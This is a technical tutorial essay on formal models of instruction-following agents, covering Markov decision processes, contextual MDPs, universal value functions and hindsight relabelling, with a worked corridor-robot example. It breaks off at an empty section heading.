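# Formal models of agents that follow instructions

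## Decision processes, instructions and a running example

The behaviour of an instruction-following agent depends on what somebody tells it to do. For example, an owner might send a household robot to the kitchen, or a clerk might ask a program to sort a mailbox. Decision theory and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns which actions to choose by trying them and receiving numerical feedback) share a standard model for agents with a task, the Markov decision process. It describes step-by-step choice under uncertainty and goes back to the operations research of the 1950s. In its basic form, it has one fixed task and no place for an instruction from outside. Anyone modelling an instruction-following agent therefore has to decide where in the model to put the instruction, and researchers have made quite different choices.

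### The Markov decision process

The agent is whatever makes the choices, and the environment is everything the agent cannot change at will. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat even a robot's motors as part of the environment. They also include the computation of its reward, because the reward defines the task.

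At each time step, the agent is in some state and picks an action. It then moves to a next state and receives a reward, which is a number, with both outcomes depending partly on chance. The dynamics are the transition probabilities, which specify how likely each next state is given the current state and action. "Markov" (after the mathematician Andrey Markov) refers to the assumption that, given the current state and action, earlier states and actions don't affect what happens next. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state more than on the world. If a robot's battery level affects what happens next, the state has to include it.

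A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. To compare policies, we score each run, usually by adding up its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount between 0 and 1. The value of a state under a policy is the expected score of a run that starts in that state and follows the policy.

In symbols, a Markov decision process is a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ):

- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
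- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. These are the dynamics.
- R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that move.
- γ is the discount.

A policy is a function π(a | s). The score of a run, which the literature calls the return, is G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, and the value V(s) is the expected return from s under π. Since a return is one reward plus a discounted return from the next state, values obey a recursive rule, the Bellman equation:

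V(s) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)], where the sum runs over all actions a and next states s′.

Sutton and Barto combine the next state and reward in one joint function, which they call the dynamics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) keeps transition probabilities and reward separate. This separation is useful for instructions because a sentence can concern only one of the two.

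Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the discount γ keeps the return finite when a run never ends and favours earlier rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step.

When the agent receives only partial or noisy observations of the state (one door in a building may look much like another), the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. The policy then has to choose actions based on the history of observations. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied techniques from operations research to these processes.

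Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis says that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, the reward. They advise designers to use the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, never how. In chess, for example, a program that earns points for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game, so it should earn points only for winning. On this view, the reward is already a sort of instruction, which a designer writes in numbers before the agent starts. Sentences are harder to fit into this view, because people use them for much more than stating what they want achieved.

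### A robot in a corridor

The running example is a robot standing in a hall, with a kitchen to the left and a bedroom to the right. There are three states (kitchen, hall, bedroom) and two actions (left, right). The robot's wheels slip, so each move succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. The discount factor is 0.9. The robot's owner gives it an instruction by naming either the kitchen or the bedroom.

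In the task version, a run (an "episode") ends as soon as the robot enters either end room. The reward is 1 if the owner named that room and 0 otherwise. Nothing happens after that, so both end rooms have value zero, and the robot has a decision to make only in the hall.

Take the policy of always heading for the named room, and write V for its value in the hall. With probability 0.8 the move works, the robot collects 1, and the episode is over. With probability 0.2 the robot is still in the hall one step later, facing exactly the problem it faced before, so its prospects are again V, but discounted by 0.9. The Bellman equation therefore reads:

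V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V

Moving the V terms to one side gives 0.82 × V = 0.8, and V is about 0.976.

The value is 0.024 short of 1 only because of discounting. The robot is certain to reach the named room eventually, after 1.25 tries on average, so without discounting the value would be exactly 1. Suppose instead that the robot makes its first move toward the wrong room and then heads for the named room if it still can. With probability 0.8, the first move takes it into the wrong room and ends the episode with no reward. With probability 0.2, its wheels slip and it stays in the hall, where it can still head for the named room. This policy is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.976, or about 0.176, so heading for the named room from the start is the best policy by a wide margin. If the owner names the other room, the best action changes from left to right and the value is still 0.976.

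Murphy teaches the same concepts with a similar corridor, a strip of three squares between two ends. Movement is deterministic, entering one particular end gives a reward of 1, and γ = 0.9. The best value is 1 from the square beside the goal, 0.9 from the middle square and 0.81 from the far square. With no randomness, only the discount makes reaching the goal quickly better than taking longer.

The corridor also has a continuing version, in which the episode never ends and the robot can leave the kitchen again, cross the hall and look into the bedroom for as long as it runs. The layout and the probabilities are the same, but whoever sets the task must now decide whether to reward the robot once for arriving in a room or at every step it spends there. The task version doesn't require this choice because its episode ends on arrival. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step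 adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while a single reward on arrival is worth only 1. An order such as "the kitchen first, then the bedroom" makes sense only in the continuing version, since the task version ends when the robot reaches the first room.

### What an instruction can do

The owner of the robot might say any of the following:

- "Go to the kitchen." This names an end state.
- "Go left, and keep going left until you are through the door." This prescribes steps.
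- "Stay out of the bedroom." This forbids something.
- "The floor in the hall is slippery." This describes the world.
- "If you find yourself still in the hall, just try the same way again." This is advice.

The same person could give all five instructions in the same tone, and a human listener would know what to do with each, but they play different roles in a decision process. The first fits Sutton and Barto's conception of reward because it specifies what counts as success and leaves the method open. The second specifies the method. If the kitchen turned out to have a second door on the right, only a robot given the first instruction could use it.

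A robot that never moves obeys the prohibition perfectly, so the prohibition only makes sense alongside some other task. It is also unclear how to formalize it. In the task version, the reward for going to the bedroom is already 0 when the owner wants the kitchen. This makes going there a wasted episode, which is surely weaker than forbidding it. A modeller could give the bedroom a negative reward, delete the action that leads there, or leave the process unchanged and rule out policies that ever enter it. Luketina and colleagues take the last approach with their example "avoid the scorpion", which they list as a constraint on policies. They list "go to the door on the far side of the room" as an explicit goal and "scorpions are fast" as information about the reward or the dynamics.

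That last kind changes nothing in the corridor, where moves fail one time in five both before and after the owner mentions the floor. It changes only what the robot knows, and only if the robot did not already know about the floor. Advice is similar. It recommends a policy, but a robot that ignores it and still reaches the kitchen has done its job.

Whether an instruction or a description helps an agent more depends on how long the agent will act on its own. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) studies this in a deliberately simple case, mushroom picking. The listener sees a patch of three mushrooms at a time, out of nine kinds, and picks one. The speaker knows the value of every colour and pattern and may say one thing before the listener makes a series of H picks. An instruction names a kind of mushroom to take, and if that kind is not in the patch, the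 listener picks at random. A description gives the value of a single feature, for instance that blue is worth −2. The model speaker gives the current pick a weight of 1/H and the later picks, whose patches are unknown, a total weight of 1 − 1/H. In simulations over all 84 possible starting patches, instructions did better when H was small, and for a single pick they reached the best possible average of 1.75. Descriptions overtook them as H grew, because knowing the value of blue still helps in the next patch, while an instruction such as "take the spotted red one" very often does not.

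In their terms, an instruction is a partial policy, which specifies the action to take in some of the states. Most people would also count "go to the kitchen" as an instruction, though it doesn't specify an action. The set-up is narrow too, because picking a mushroom doesn't affect which mushrooms come next. There are therefore no dynamics to describe, and a sentence like the one about the slippery floor has no counterpart. The contrast still applies to the corridor. "Go left" works in this hall but not in a flat where the kitchen is on the right, while "what I want is in the kitchen" works in both.

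### When the agent could do without the words

Luketina and colleagues classify the research differently, by whether the agent needs the text. In language-conditional tasks it does, because the task is to carry out an instruction or because the agent perceives and acts through text, as in a text adventure. In language-assisted tasks the agent could in principle succeed without the text, which only makes learning easier. They illustrate both with a platform video game. Following directions down a ladder and across to a rope is a language-conditional task. The task is language-assisted if the player can read in the manual that a key opens doors of its own colour.

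In the corridor example, whether the robot needs the instruction "go to the kitchen" depends on the task, not on the wording. Suppose the owner always wants the kitchen, and the robot gets a reward of 1 each time it goes there. The instruction is then a convenience, because the robot could learn the same thing from a modest number of trips without it. But if the owner picks the room anew for each trip, the robot needs the instruction. The hall looks the same whichever room the owner picks, so no amount of practice can show the robot which room is right before it enters one.

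Luketina and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups overlap. For example, an agent given a long sequence of instructions could often solve the underlying problem without them, but the instructions help by breaking it into parts or supplying extra rewards along the way. Researchers still use the distinction, and *Inductive Biases for Zero-shot Systematic Generalization in Language-informed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies instruction following as a task that requires language.

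"Instruction" can also mean advice that helps an agent with a task without changing the task. *Select-to-Act* (Zhang, Koziak and Guo, 2026) adds a set of instructions to the decision process as a sixth entry, alongside the dynamics and the reward. Each instruction is a one-sentence tip that helps at some stage of the task, and the tips together usually fall short of a full procedure. The agent therefore learns one policy for choosing the tip that fits the moment and another for acting on it over the next few steps. Neither the transition probabilities nor the reward depends on the instructions, so removing them leaves the same task, only harder to learn. They are like the instructions in a manual, whereas the owner who says "kitchen" is giving a different kind of instruction.

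Models of agents that follow instructions differ in which part of the decision process, if any, an instruction changes. An instruction might change the reward, the available actions or the dynamics, or it might affect only the policy or what the agent knows. Usually the instruction is treated as a parameter of the reward, which the contextual Markov decision process makes precise. The hall, the two doors and the slipping wheels are then the same whichever room the owner names.

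## The instruction as a parameter of the reward: contextual Markov decision processes

Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) introduced the name "contextual Markov decision process" in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. Their first example is a large content website that chooses which articles and advertisements to show. How a visitor moves from page to page depends on age, gender, location and device, which stay fixed during a visit. Their other examples are blood sugar in diabetes patients, which varies with age and gender, and humidity readings, which depend on where the instrument stands. They call such a fixed background variable the context.

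In their definition, a contextual Markov decision process is a tuple (C, S, A, M). C is the set of contexts, and S and A are the states and actions. M is a function that assigns a Markov decision process to each context c:

M(c) = (S, A, P_c, R_c, μ_c)

μ_c gives the probability of each starting state. The starting probabilities, the dynamics P_c and the reward R_c may all differ between contexts, while the states and actions stay the same. The environment picks a context at the start of each episode, at random or in some other way, and keeps it until the episode ends. The tuple has no discount factor because Hallak and colleagues add up the rewards over a finite number of steps.

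In the corridor, the context is the room that the owner names, and M("kitchen") and M("bedroom") differ only in which arrival earns the reward.

The definition also covers contexts that change more than the reward. *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study the order in which a learner should practise its tasks, and lists goal location, maze layout and the environment's physical properties as possible contexts. Moving the goal changes only the reward, but moving a maze wall changes where the agent's steps take it.

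### The website and the robot

Hallak and colleagues spend most of their paper on a case that is almost the reverse of instruction following. The learner can't observe the context, which in the website example is who is visiting. To keep the problem simple, they also assume that the reward and the starting probabilities are the same in every context, so only the dynamics vary. A robot that has just heard "kitchen" can observe its context, and the instruction changes its reward but not its dynamics.

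The learner on the website has to work out the context from behaviour. Hallak and colleagues propose four stages for this. The learner first sorts recorded visits into K clusters with similar transitions and estimates a model for each. When a new visitor arrives, it explores for a few steps, decides which cluster the visitor belongs to, and then uses the best policy for that cluster. The learner loses some reward on every visit before it identifies the visitor, so its total loss compared with an agent that knew each context from the start grows in proportion to the number of visits.

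This method would not help a robot that missed its instruction, because the wheels slip equally often whichever room the owner has in mind.

Hallak and colleagues note briefly that when a learner can see which of K contexts it is in, it can simply learn K different models. The problem becomes interesting only when there are so many contexts that the learner must generalise from one to another. Instructions in ordinary language soon become that numerous. Twenty verbs and fifty nouns make a thousand two-word commands, and a robot can't practise each of them from scratch.

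### The reward-only case

Recent work on instruction following usually writes the shared dynamics into the definition. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games*, for example, add a set of conditions to the ordinary decision process and let the reward depend on the condition, while a single transition function serves all conditions. With instructions as the conditions, this is the reward-only case:

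- S, A, P and γ are the states, actions, dynamics and discount of an ordinary Markov decision process.
- L is the set of instructions, and ρ(ℓ) is the probability that the user gives instruction ℓ.
- R(s, a, s′, ℓ) is the reward for moving from s to s′ with action a under instruction ℓ.

The transition function P doesn't depend on the instruction ℓ. The agent sees ℓ at the start and follows an instruction-conditioned policy π(a | s, ℓ). It aims to maximize the expected return, averaged over the instructions the user might give.

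Papers define the reward in different ways. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of 1 for completing the instruction and 0 otherwise. *Policy Adaptation via Language Optimization* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot arm that follows free-form sentences. The paper also assumes a contextual Markov decision process with one set of transition probabilities, in which each sentence picks out a set of states for the robot to reach. The robot learns by imitating demonstrations, so the paper can leave the reward implicit.

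The football instructions of Sun and colleagues are harder to express as a reward. A coach might ask a team to put defence first and counterattack quickly when possible. The team never completes this instruction, and it is hard to write a rule for judging whether the team is following it. Sun and colleagues therefore identify ten player behaviours and give each a weight that scales its reward. During training they vary the weights from episode to episode and give them to the policy as input. A separate language model learns to translate the coach's instruction into these weights, which are the parameters of the reward.

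The reward-only case assumes that the environment's dynamics don't depend on the instruction. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) uses "goal" for something that changes only the reward, and "task" for something that may also change the dynamics. "Go to the kitchen" is a goal in this sense, but "Go to the kitchen, and carry this tray" might not be if the tray makes the robot's wheels slip more often.

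### Pairing states with instructions

One can turn the whole family into a single ordinary decision process by making the instruction part of the state, as Sun and colleagues mention in passing. Each state of the new process is a pair (s, ℓ). Its dynamics and reward are:

- P̄((s′, ℓ′) | (s, ℓ), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if ℓ′ = ℓ, and 0 otherwise.
- R̄((s, ℓ), a, (s′, ℓ)) = R(s, a, s′, ℓ).

The first line means that actions move the agent from state to state as before and never alter the instruction. An instruction-conditioned policy for the family is an ordinary policy for the paired process, since it chooses an action based on the pair of state and instruction. Any theorem or learning algorithm for Markov decision processes therefore applies to the paired process.

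The corridor has six such pairs, three for each instruction. A robot in (hall, "kitchen") can reach (kitchen, "kitchen") or (bedroom, "kitchen"), but no action can take it to (hall, "bedroom"). The process therefore consists of two separate corridors, and the owner decides at the start which one the robot is in.

Hallak and colleagues object to this construction, arguing that adding an unchanging context to the state produces disconnected chains and makes it harder for the model to generalise. They prefer a separate, smaller transition matrix for each context. In the reward-only case the waste is even greater, because the disconnected parts are exact copies of one another. A learner that treated the six pairs as unrelated would have to discover twice that the wheels slip, and with a thousand instructions it would have to discover this a thousand times. The construction is still useful for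 proofs, and it causes trouble only if the learner cannot tell which part of each pair is the state and which is the instruction.

A contextual decision process is a different model with a similar name. In *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016) use "context" for whatever the agent bases its next action on, such as the current state, the last four frames of a video game, or everything the agent has observed so far. This context changes from step to step, and they contrast it with the static context of Hallak and colleagues. In the corridor, the context in Jiang and colleagues' sense would be the pair (hall, "kitchen") together with the number of the current step, so the instruction would be only part of it.

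Jiang and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of episodes a learner needs. The bound grows with the square of the Bellman rank, which for a process with a plain table of states is at most the number of states. In the corridor, pairing raises the number of states from three to six, so the bound increases about fourfold. This is a worst-case bound that does not reflect the fact that the two halves are copies, but it roughly illustrates the objection to pairing.

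### One policy for every instruction

When instructions change only the reward, an agent can, at least in principle, get better at following one without getting worse at following another.

Fix an instruction ℓ. What remains is an ordinary Markov decision process. If it has finitely many states and actions and a discount below 1, a standard theorem guarantees that some policy π*_ℓ achieves the highest possible value from every state at once. Now combine these policies into one:

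π*(a | s, ℓ) = π*_ℓ(a | s)

The instruction ℓ stays the same for the whole episode, so π* chooses actions exactly as π*_ℓ would and has the same value. No policy has a higher value under ℓ, because π*_ℓ is optimal for ℓ. This holds for every instruction, so π* is optimal for each of them and therefore also on average, however often the user gives each one.

The proof does not use the assumption of shared dynamics, so it would still hold if the floor were more slippery under one instruction than another. It requires that the agent can see the instruction, that the instruction stays the same during the episode, and that the policy can be any function of state and instruction. Real agents often do not meet the last condition. A neural network of limited size, trained on limited experience, can get worse at one instruction while it improves at others.

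The robot in the corridor loses half its expected value if it can't use the instruction. Suppose that the owner names each room half the time, and that a robot that ignores the instruction goes left from the hall with probability p. If the owner named the kitchen, the robot's value V satisfies V = 0.8p + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives about 0.976 × p. If the owner named the bedroom, the same calculation gives 0.976 × (1 − p). The average is 0.488 for any p, so always going left, always going right and tossing a coin are equally good. Changing direction after a slip doesn't help either, because a slip is equally likely in both directions.

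The best instruction-conditioned policy earns 0.976, so hearing the instruction is worth 0.488 to this robot.

### What shared dynamics buy

Assuming shared dynamics reduces how much the robot has to learn. Suppose it builds a world model, an estimate of the dynamics. Written as a table, the corridor's dynamics have 18 entries, one for each combination of state, action and next state. If the dynamics could differ between instructions, a robot with a thousand instructions would have to estimate 18,000 entries. When only the reward depends on the instruction, it has to estimate just 18, and every move it makes improves the estimates for all thousand instructions.

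When the owner gives a new instruction, the robot can work out the best policy from its world model without trial runs, as long as it has the reward function for that instruction. Learning a reward function from text is a separate problem.

Schaul and colleagues use action values to share experience between goals without building a world model. Q(s, a, g) is the expected return of an agent that takes action a in state s and then pursues goal g as well as possible. In the hall, going left is worth 0.976 under "kitchen" and going right is worth 0.176; under "bedroom" the values are swapped. An agent that knows these values follows an instruction by choosing the action with the higher value under that instruction.

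An earlier system called Horde learned a separate value function for each goal, all from the same stream of experience. Nothing in such a collection helps with a goal that isn't on the list, and the collection grows with every goal that somebody adds. A universal value function approximator is a single function, usually a neural network, that takes the goal as an additional input. One way to train it repeats four steps:

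1. Pick a recorded transition (s, a, s′) at random.
2. Pick a goal g at random, ignoring the goal that the agent was pursuing at the time.
3. Compute the reward that this transition would have earned under g.
4. Move Q(s, a, g) part of the way toward that reward plus the discounted value, under g, of the best action in s′.

With α as the size of the adjustment, the fourth step is:

Q(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a, g) + α · [R_g(s, a, s′) + γ_g(s′) · max Q(s′, a′, g)], where the maximum runs over all actions a′

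The discount γ_g depends on the goal g because it drops to zero once the agent reaches g, which has the same effect as ending the episode.

Suppose the owner asked for the bedroom, but the robot went left and entered the kitchen. All four values start at zero, and α is 0.5. This transition gives a reward of 0 for the goal "bedroom" and 1 for the goal "kitchen", so the value of going left stays at 0 for "bedroom" and rises to 0.5 for "kitchen". In a new episode, the robot tries left again and its wheels slip. The target for "kitchen" is now 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the value falls to 0.475. If the robot keeps trying both directions and α shrinks gradually, the values for each goal settle at 0.976 for the direction that leads to the goal room and 0.176 for the other direction, whichever room the owner asked for during the trials.

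This only works with an off-policy learning algorithm, which can learn about one way of behaving from a record of another. The owner's request may well have influenced which way the robot turned, but it didn't influence what happened after the robot turned left.

Schaul and colleagues also wanted the function to work for goals it had not been trained on. In their most effective design, one network turns the state into a list of numbers and another turns the goal into a list of the same length. A simple operation on the two lists, such as multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products, gives the value. To train the networks, they first arrange known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, then find a list for each row and column that together reproduce the table. The two networks then learn to produce these lists. In a small maze with deadly lava blocks,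 training this way was about ten times faster than training the networks directly.

The results on new goals depended on how much they differed from the training goals. When a random half of the positions in the lava maze served as training goals, the function performed well enough to be useful on the other half. In another test, in a four-room maze, the training goals were in three rooms and the test goals were in the fourth. The resulting policy scored 24 per cent, on a scale where random movement scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where each goal was to eat a particular pellet, a function trained on 29 pellets produced reasonable value maps for five others.

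The four-step procedure worked less smoothly. It tended to be unstable and its policies remained suboptimal, though they generalised well once training covered about a quarter of all combinations of state and goal. The design is still in use, and *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) presents it as a method for industrial control, where the goal is often a setpoint, the value at which a controller should hold some quantity.

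All of these goals are positions or sets of coordinates, which are much more convenient to use as goals than sentences are. Schaul and colleagues deliberately do not address where goals come from or how to represent them.

### Replaying failures as successes

Picking replay goals at random works in a corridor with two rooms, where half of the random goals match what the robot did, but it fails when there are very many goals. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, the goal is a particular row, and the agent receives −1 at every step until its row matches the goal. With 50 bits there are about 10¹⁵ possible rows. An agent that flips bits at random will practically never reach its goal, so it receives −1 at every step and learns nothing. Replaying its experience with another random goal also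 gives it −1 at every step.

Their solution is to replay each episode with a goal that the agent did reach. A hockey player whose shot goes wide of the net has still learned how to hit that spot on the ice. This kind of relabelling needs two things beyond an off-policy learning algorithm. There must be a way of computing the reward for any transition and any goal, and there must be a map m from states to goals, such that m(s) is a goal that state s fulfils. The procedure is:

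1. Pick a goal g and a starting state, and let the agent act for one episode with g as an input to its policy.
2. Store every transition together with g and the reward that it earned under g.
3. Choose one or more additional goals g′. In the simplest version this is m(s_T), the goal that the final state of the episode fulfils.
4. Compute the reward of every transition again under g′, and store the transition a second time with g′ in place of g.
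5. Train the action values on random samples from everything in storage, and start again.

Relabelling is justified for the same reason as universal value functions, because the goal affects the agent's actions but not the dynamics. If the bit-flipping agent ends on a row other than its goal, the record still correctly shows how to reach that row. With relabelling, the learning algorithm easily solved the problem with as many as 50 bits, compared with at most 13 without it.

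Andrychowicz and colleagues then gave a simulated robot arm three tasks: pushing a box to a target position on a table, hitting a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and picking up a box and holding it at a target in the air. The goal was the desired position of the object, and m returned its actual position. The reward indicated only whether the object was close enough to the target. Without relabelling, the learning algorithm failed at all three tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states led only to some progress on sliding. With relabelling, the arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly, although half of the training episodes for lifting started with the box already in its grip.

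The best way to choose replay goals was to take, for each transition, four or eight states from later in the same episode and use the goals they fulfilled. No other method came close to solving the sliding task. Goals from random moments in the whole training history worked worst, as one would expect from the bits. Using more than eight states per transition also worsened performance, because few records with the original goals remained in the mix.

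They also trained the arm on a single target position, to see whether relabelling helps when only one goal matters. Relabelling did help, but the arm learned even faster when the target varied between training episodes, which suggests that an agent can learn to carry out one instruction faster by practising others as well.

Finally, they put the lifting policy on a physical robot, where it succeeded in two trials out of five. They traced the failures to small errors in the robot's estimate of the box's position. After they retrained the policy in simulation with random errors of about a centimetre, it succeeded in all five. Five trials are very few, but the policy had never trained on the physical robot.

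Hindsight replay can be used without neural networks. *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) combines it with a learner built from explicit rules.

### Finding words for what the agent did

The map m is trivial for a robot arm, since the position of the box is part of the state. Instructions in ordinary language have no such simple map. A robot that ends up in the kitchen has fulfilled "go to the kitchen", "find a room with a sink" and "get out of the hall", but a person or a program has to write these sentences. Earlier methods relied on templates or human annotators for this, while Zhang and colleagues use a language model.

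Their test environment is Craftax-Classic, a survival game in which the player collects wood, builds tools, eats, sleeps and fights zombies. The game's 22 achievements, such as "collect wood" or "make iron pickaxe", serve as the test instructions. At each step, the game also provides a one-sentence description of what the player is facing, what is nearby, and the player's inventory, health and hunger.

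Training runs in 64 copies of the game at once. In each copy, the policy receives an instruction and plays for a while. A program then converts the record into text, step by step, and prompts a fairly small language model, Qwen3-8B, to infer which instruction the policy was following. The model proposes several, and the policy trains on the record as an attempt at each one. New proposals also go into a small pool of instructions. The next episodes draw from this pool, favoring instructions at which the policy succeeds some of the time.

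The reward is approximate too. A language encoder turns each instruction into a vector, and the method also represents each transition in the game as a vector. It then measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the transition counts as completing the instruction and the episode ends. The agent never sees the game's own rewards during training, and Zhang and colleagues use them only to evaluate it afterwards.

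They compared the method with three others built on the same learning algorithm. One trained on the 22 instructions with the same similarity reward, another trained on them with the game's own, always correct, reward, and the third used a language model to suggest goals for exploration. Averaged over three training runs, the agent with relabelling completed about 10 of the 22 instructions, and the others each completed fewer than four. An instruction counts as completed if the agent ever succeeds at it, which is a generous standard. The agent with relabelling had a mean success rate of 33 per cent across all instructions. It did far better on some of the harder ones, such as placing a table (96 per cent), defeating a zombie (88 per cent) and making a wooden pickaxe (77 per cent), at which the other methods failed entirely.

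Zhang and colleagues included an agent trained with the correct reward as a rough upper limit on performance, but relabelling easily beat it. A correct reward is of little use to an agent that never earns it, and an agent that has not yet placed a table will not make a pickaxe by chance. Relabelled episodes gave the other agent something to learn from before it could complete such tasks. However, the method also chooses which instructions to practise, so relabelling may not explain the whole difference.

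Zhang and colleagues then reworded the instructions. "Collect wood", for instance, became a request to pick up logs from the ground, or a remark that the inventory needs wood and several trees should be cut down. The agent with relabelling still did better than the others. The other agents' scores hardly changed, but this probably isn't evidence of robustness, because those agents succeeded at the same few instructions every time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that they were repeating simple routines regardless of the instruction.

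Relabelling did worse on one instruction, "wake up", where the agent with the correct reward succeeded 91 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the pool, which held only ten instructions in their experiments. The agent gets little practice on an instruction that rarely enters the pool, and gradually forgets it. The proof that one policy can be optimal for every instruction assumed a policy without such limits.

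### When relabelling goes wrong

Relabelling with a language model works only as well as the labels are accurate. Zhang and colleagues report that the model sometimes proposes inaccurate instructions, because it lacks information about the game or fails to follow a long record, and they add instructions generated by fixed rules. The similarity threshold can also cause errors. A low threshold gives the agent more frequent rewards and faster early progress, but it also rewards partly completed tasks, and the agent performs worse in the end.

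Wrong labels do more harm when they are consistent than when they are random. Suppose that a labeller judges each arrival in the corridor and gets it wrong with probability e. Under "kitchen", arriving in the kitchen then earns 1 − e on average and arriving in the bedroom earns e. Going left remains the better choice as long as e is below one half, so the robot can still learn to go to the kitchen from a labeller that is wrong 30 per cent of the time. But if the labeller consistently calls the kitchen "the bedroom", the robot will learn to go to the wrong room every time, and nothing in its training will correct it, because the labels are its only source of reward.

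Relabelling can mislead the agent even if every label is correct. *ARCHER* (2018) proposes a correction for bias in hindsight replay and compares this bias to hindsight bias in people, who overestimate how likely an outcome was once they know it happened. In the corridor, such a bias can arise if the robot moves at random until it enters a room, and then stores the episode only under the name of that room. Every episode stored under "kitchen" ends in the kitchen. If the robot tried to go right in one of these episodes, the wheels must have slipped, because otherwise it would have ended up in the bedroom. In these records, going right therefore only ever delays the robot by one step. The estimated value of going right under "kitchen" is about 0.89, while the true value is 0.176.

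Andrychowicz and colleagues always keep a copy of each episode with its original goal, which restores the missing failures to the data. Schaul and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the replay goal without looking at the outcome, but when there are many goals, most of these replays earn no reward. The more a method favours goals the agent happened to achieve, the more it learns from each episode, but the more it needs to correct for this bias.

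A deeper problem arises if the dynamics depend on the instruction. Suppose that whenever the owner names a room, she also shuts the door to the other one. Going left then never works when she asks for the bedroom, but still works 80 per cent of the time when she asks for the kitchen. If the robot tries going left equally often under both instructions and replays all of its experience under both names, it will estimate that going left works 40 per cent of the time. The value of going to the kitchen then satisfies V = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 × V, which gives 0.870 instead of 0.976. In this corridor the robot would still turn the correct way. But if it could call a second robot to do the job, for a sure reward of 0.9, it would do so when it should have gone itself.

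The error in this example comes from using experience gathered under one instruction as evidence about what happens under another. Every label is correct, and more data would not help. Including the doors in the state fixes the problem. Going left with the kitchen door shut is then a different situation from going left with it open, so the dynamics given the state no longer depend on the instruction, and the robot can once again safely relabel its experience. If the robot can't see the doors, it should keep the records for the two instructions apart, as in the general model of Hallak and colleagues, and learn each set of dynamics separately.

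## Turning commands into rewards: an experiment in simulated houses

The owner of the corridor robot chooses between two instructions, so a two-position switch would work as well as words. But a contextual Markov decision process can have any set of contexts, including sentences. Sodhani, Zhang and Pineau (2021), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Context-based Representations*, use sentences as contexts for ten tasks of a simulated robot arm. A pretrained language model turns a short description of each task into a list of numbers, which a single policy receives as its context. The policy succeeded 84 per cent of the time, compared with 49 to 75 per cent for six other ways of training one policy and 90 per cent for a separate agent per task. Sodhani and colleagues argue that descriptions show how tasks are related. Two commands to pour something share a word as well as a skill, but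 labelling the tasks 3 and 7 would not show that connection. The descriptions can't explain the whole gain, though, because the method that reached 75 per cent also used them.

With ten fixed tasks and one description for each, a sentence is still little more than a label for a task. Following instructions gets harder when people can say whatever they like.

### When the context is a sentence

A robot that takes orders from people will hear sentences that weren't in its training. A person who understands "clean the bedroom" and "go to the kitchen" also understands "clean the kitchen", but if tasks are only numbered, nobody can work out task 11 from knowing tasks 1 to 10. The reward-only case doesn't require similar sentences to have similar rewards, so a learner has to pick up these regularities from examples.

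Different sentences can also mean the same thing. *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) uses L_i for the set of all sentences that describe task i. "Pick up the blue marker" and "grasp and lift the blue marker" are in the same set. People vary their wording a lot. *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Langford and Artzi, 2017) shows five descriptions of the same move with toy blocks, from a full sentence about rows and open spaces to "Toyota, right side of SRI" (the blocks carry company logos). In the reward-only case, two such paraphrases ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are separate instructions that happen to satisfy R(s, a, s′, ℓ₁) = R(s, a, s′, ℓ₂) for every move.

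One sentence can also describe several tasks. "Pick up the marker" fits both the blue marker and the green one, so Nair and colleagues require only that the learned reward match some task that the sentence describes. But the speaker may have had a particular marker in mind, and then the true reward depends on more than the sentence. Suppose the owner of the corridor robot says "go to the room with the window", but both rooms have one, and she wants each of them half the time. The robot can't do better than 0.488, the same as it would get by ignoring her. It would need more evidence to do better, for instance from a model of how she chooses her words.

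Finally, a programmer can write down the reward function for two rooms, but for an open-ended set of sentences a program must learn it from examples. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *InCLET*, point out that pretrained language models learn their numerical representations of sentences independently of any control task, so the representations may not capture what matters for the task. To address this, they have a language model describe a situation before and after somebody carries out the instruction. They then write the two descriptions with an arrow between them and use the model's internal state at the arrow as the context.

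### Why a reward might transfer better than a policy

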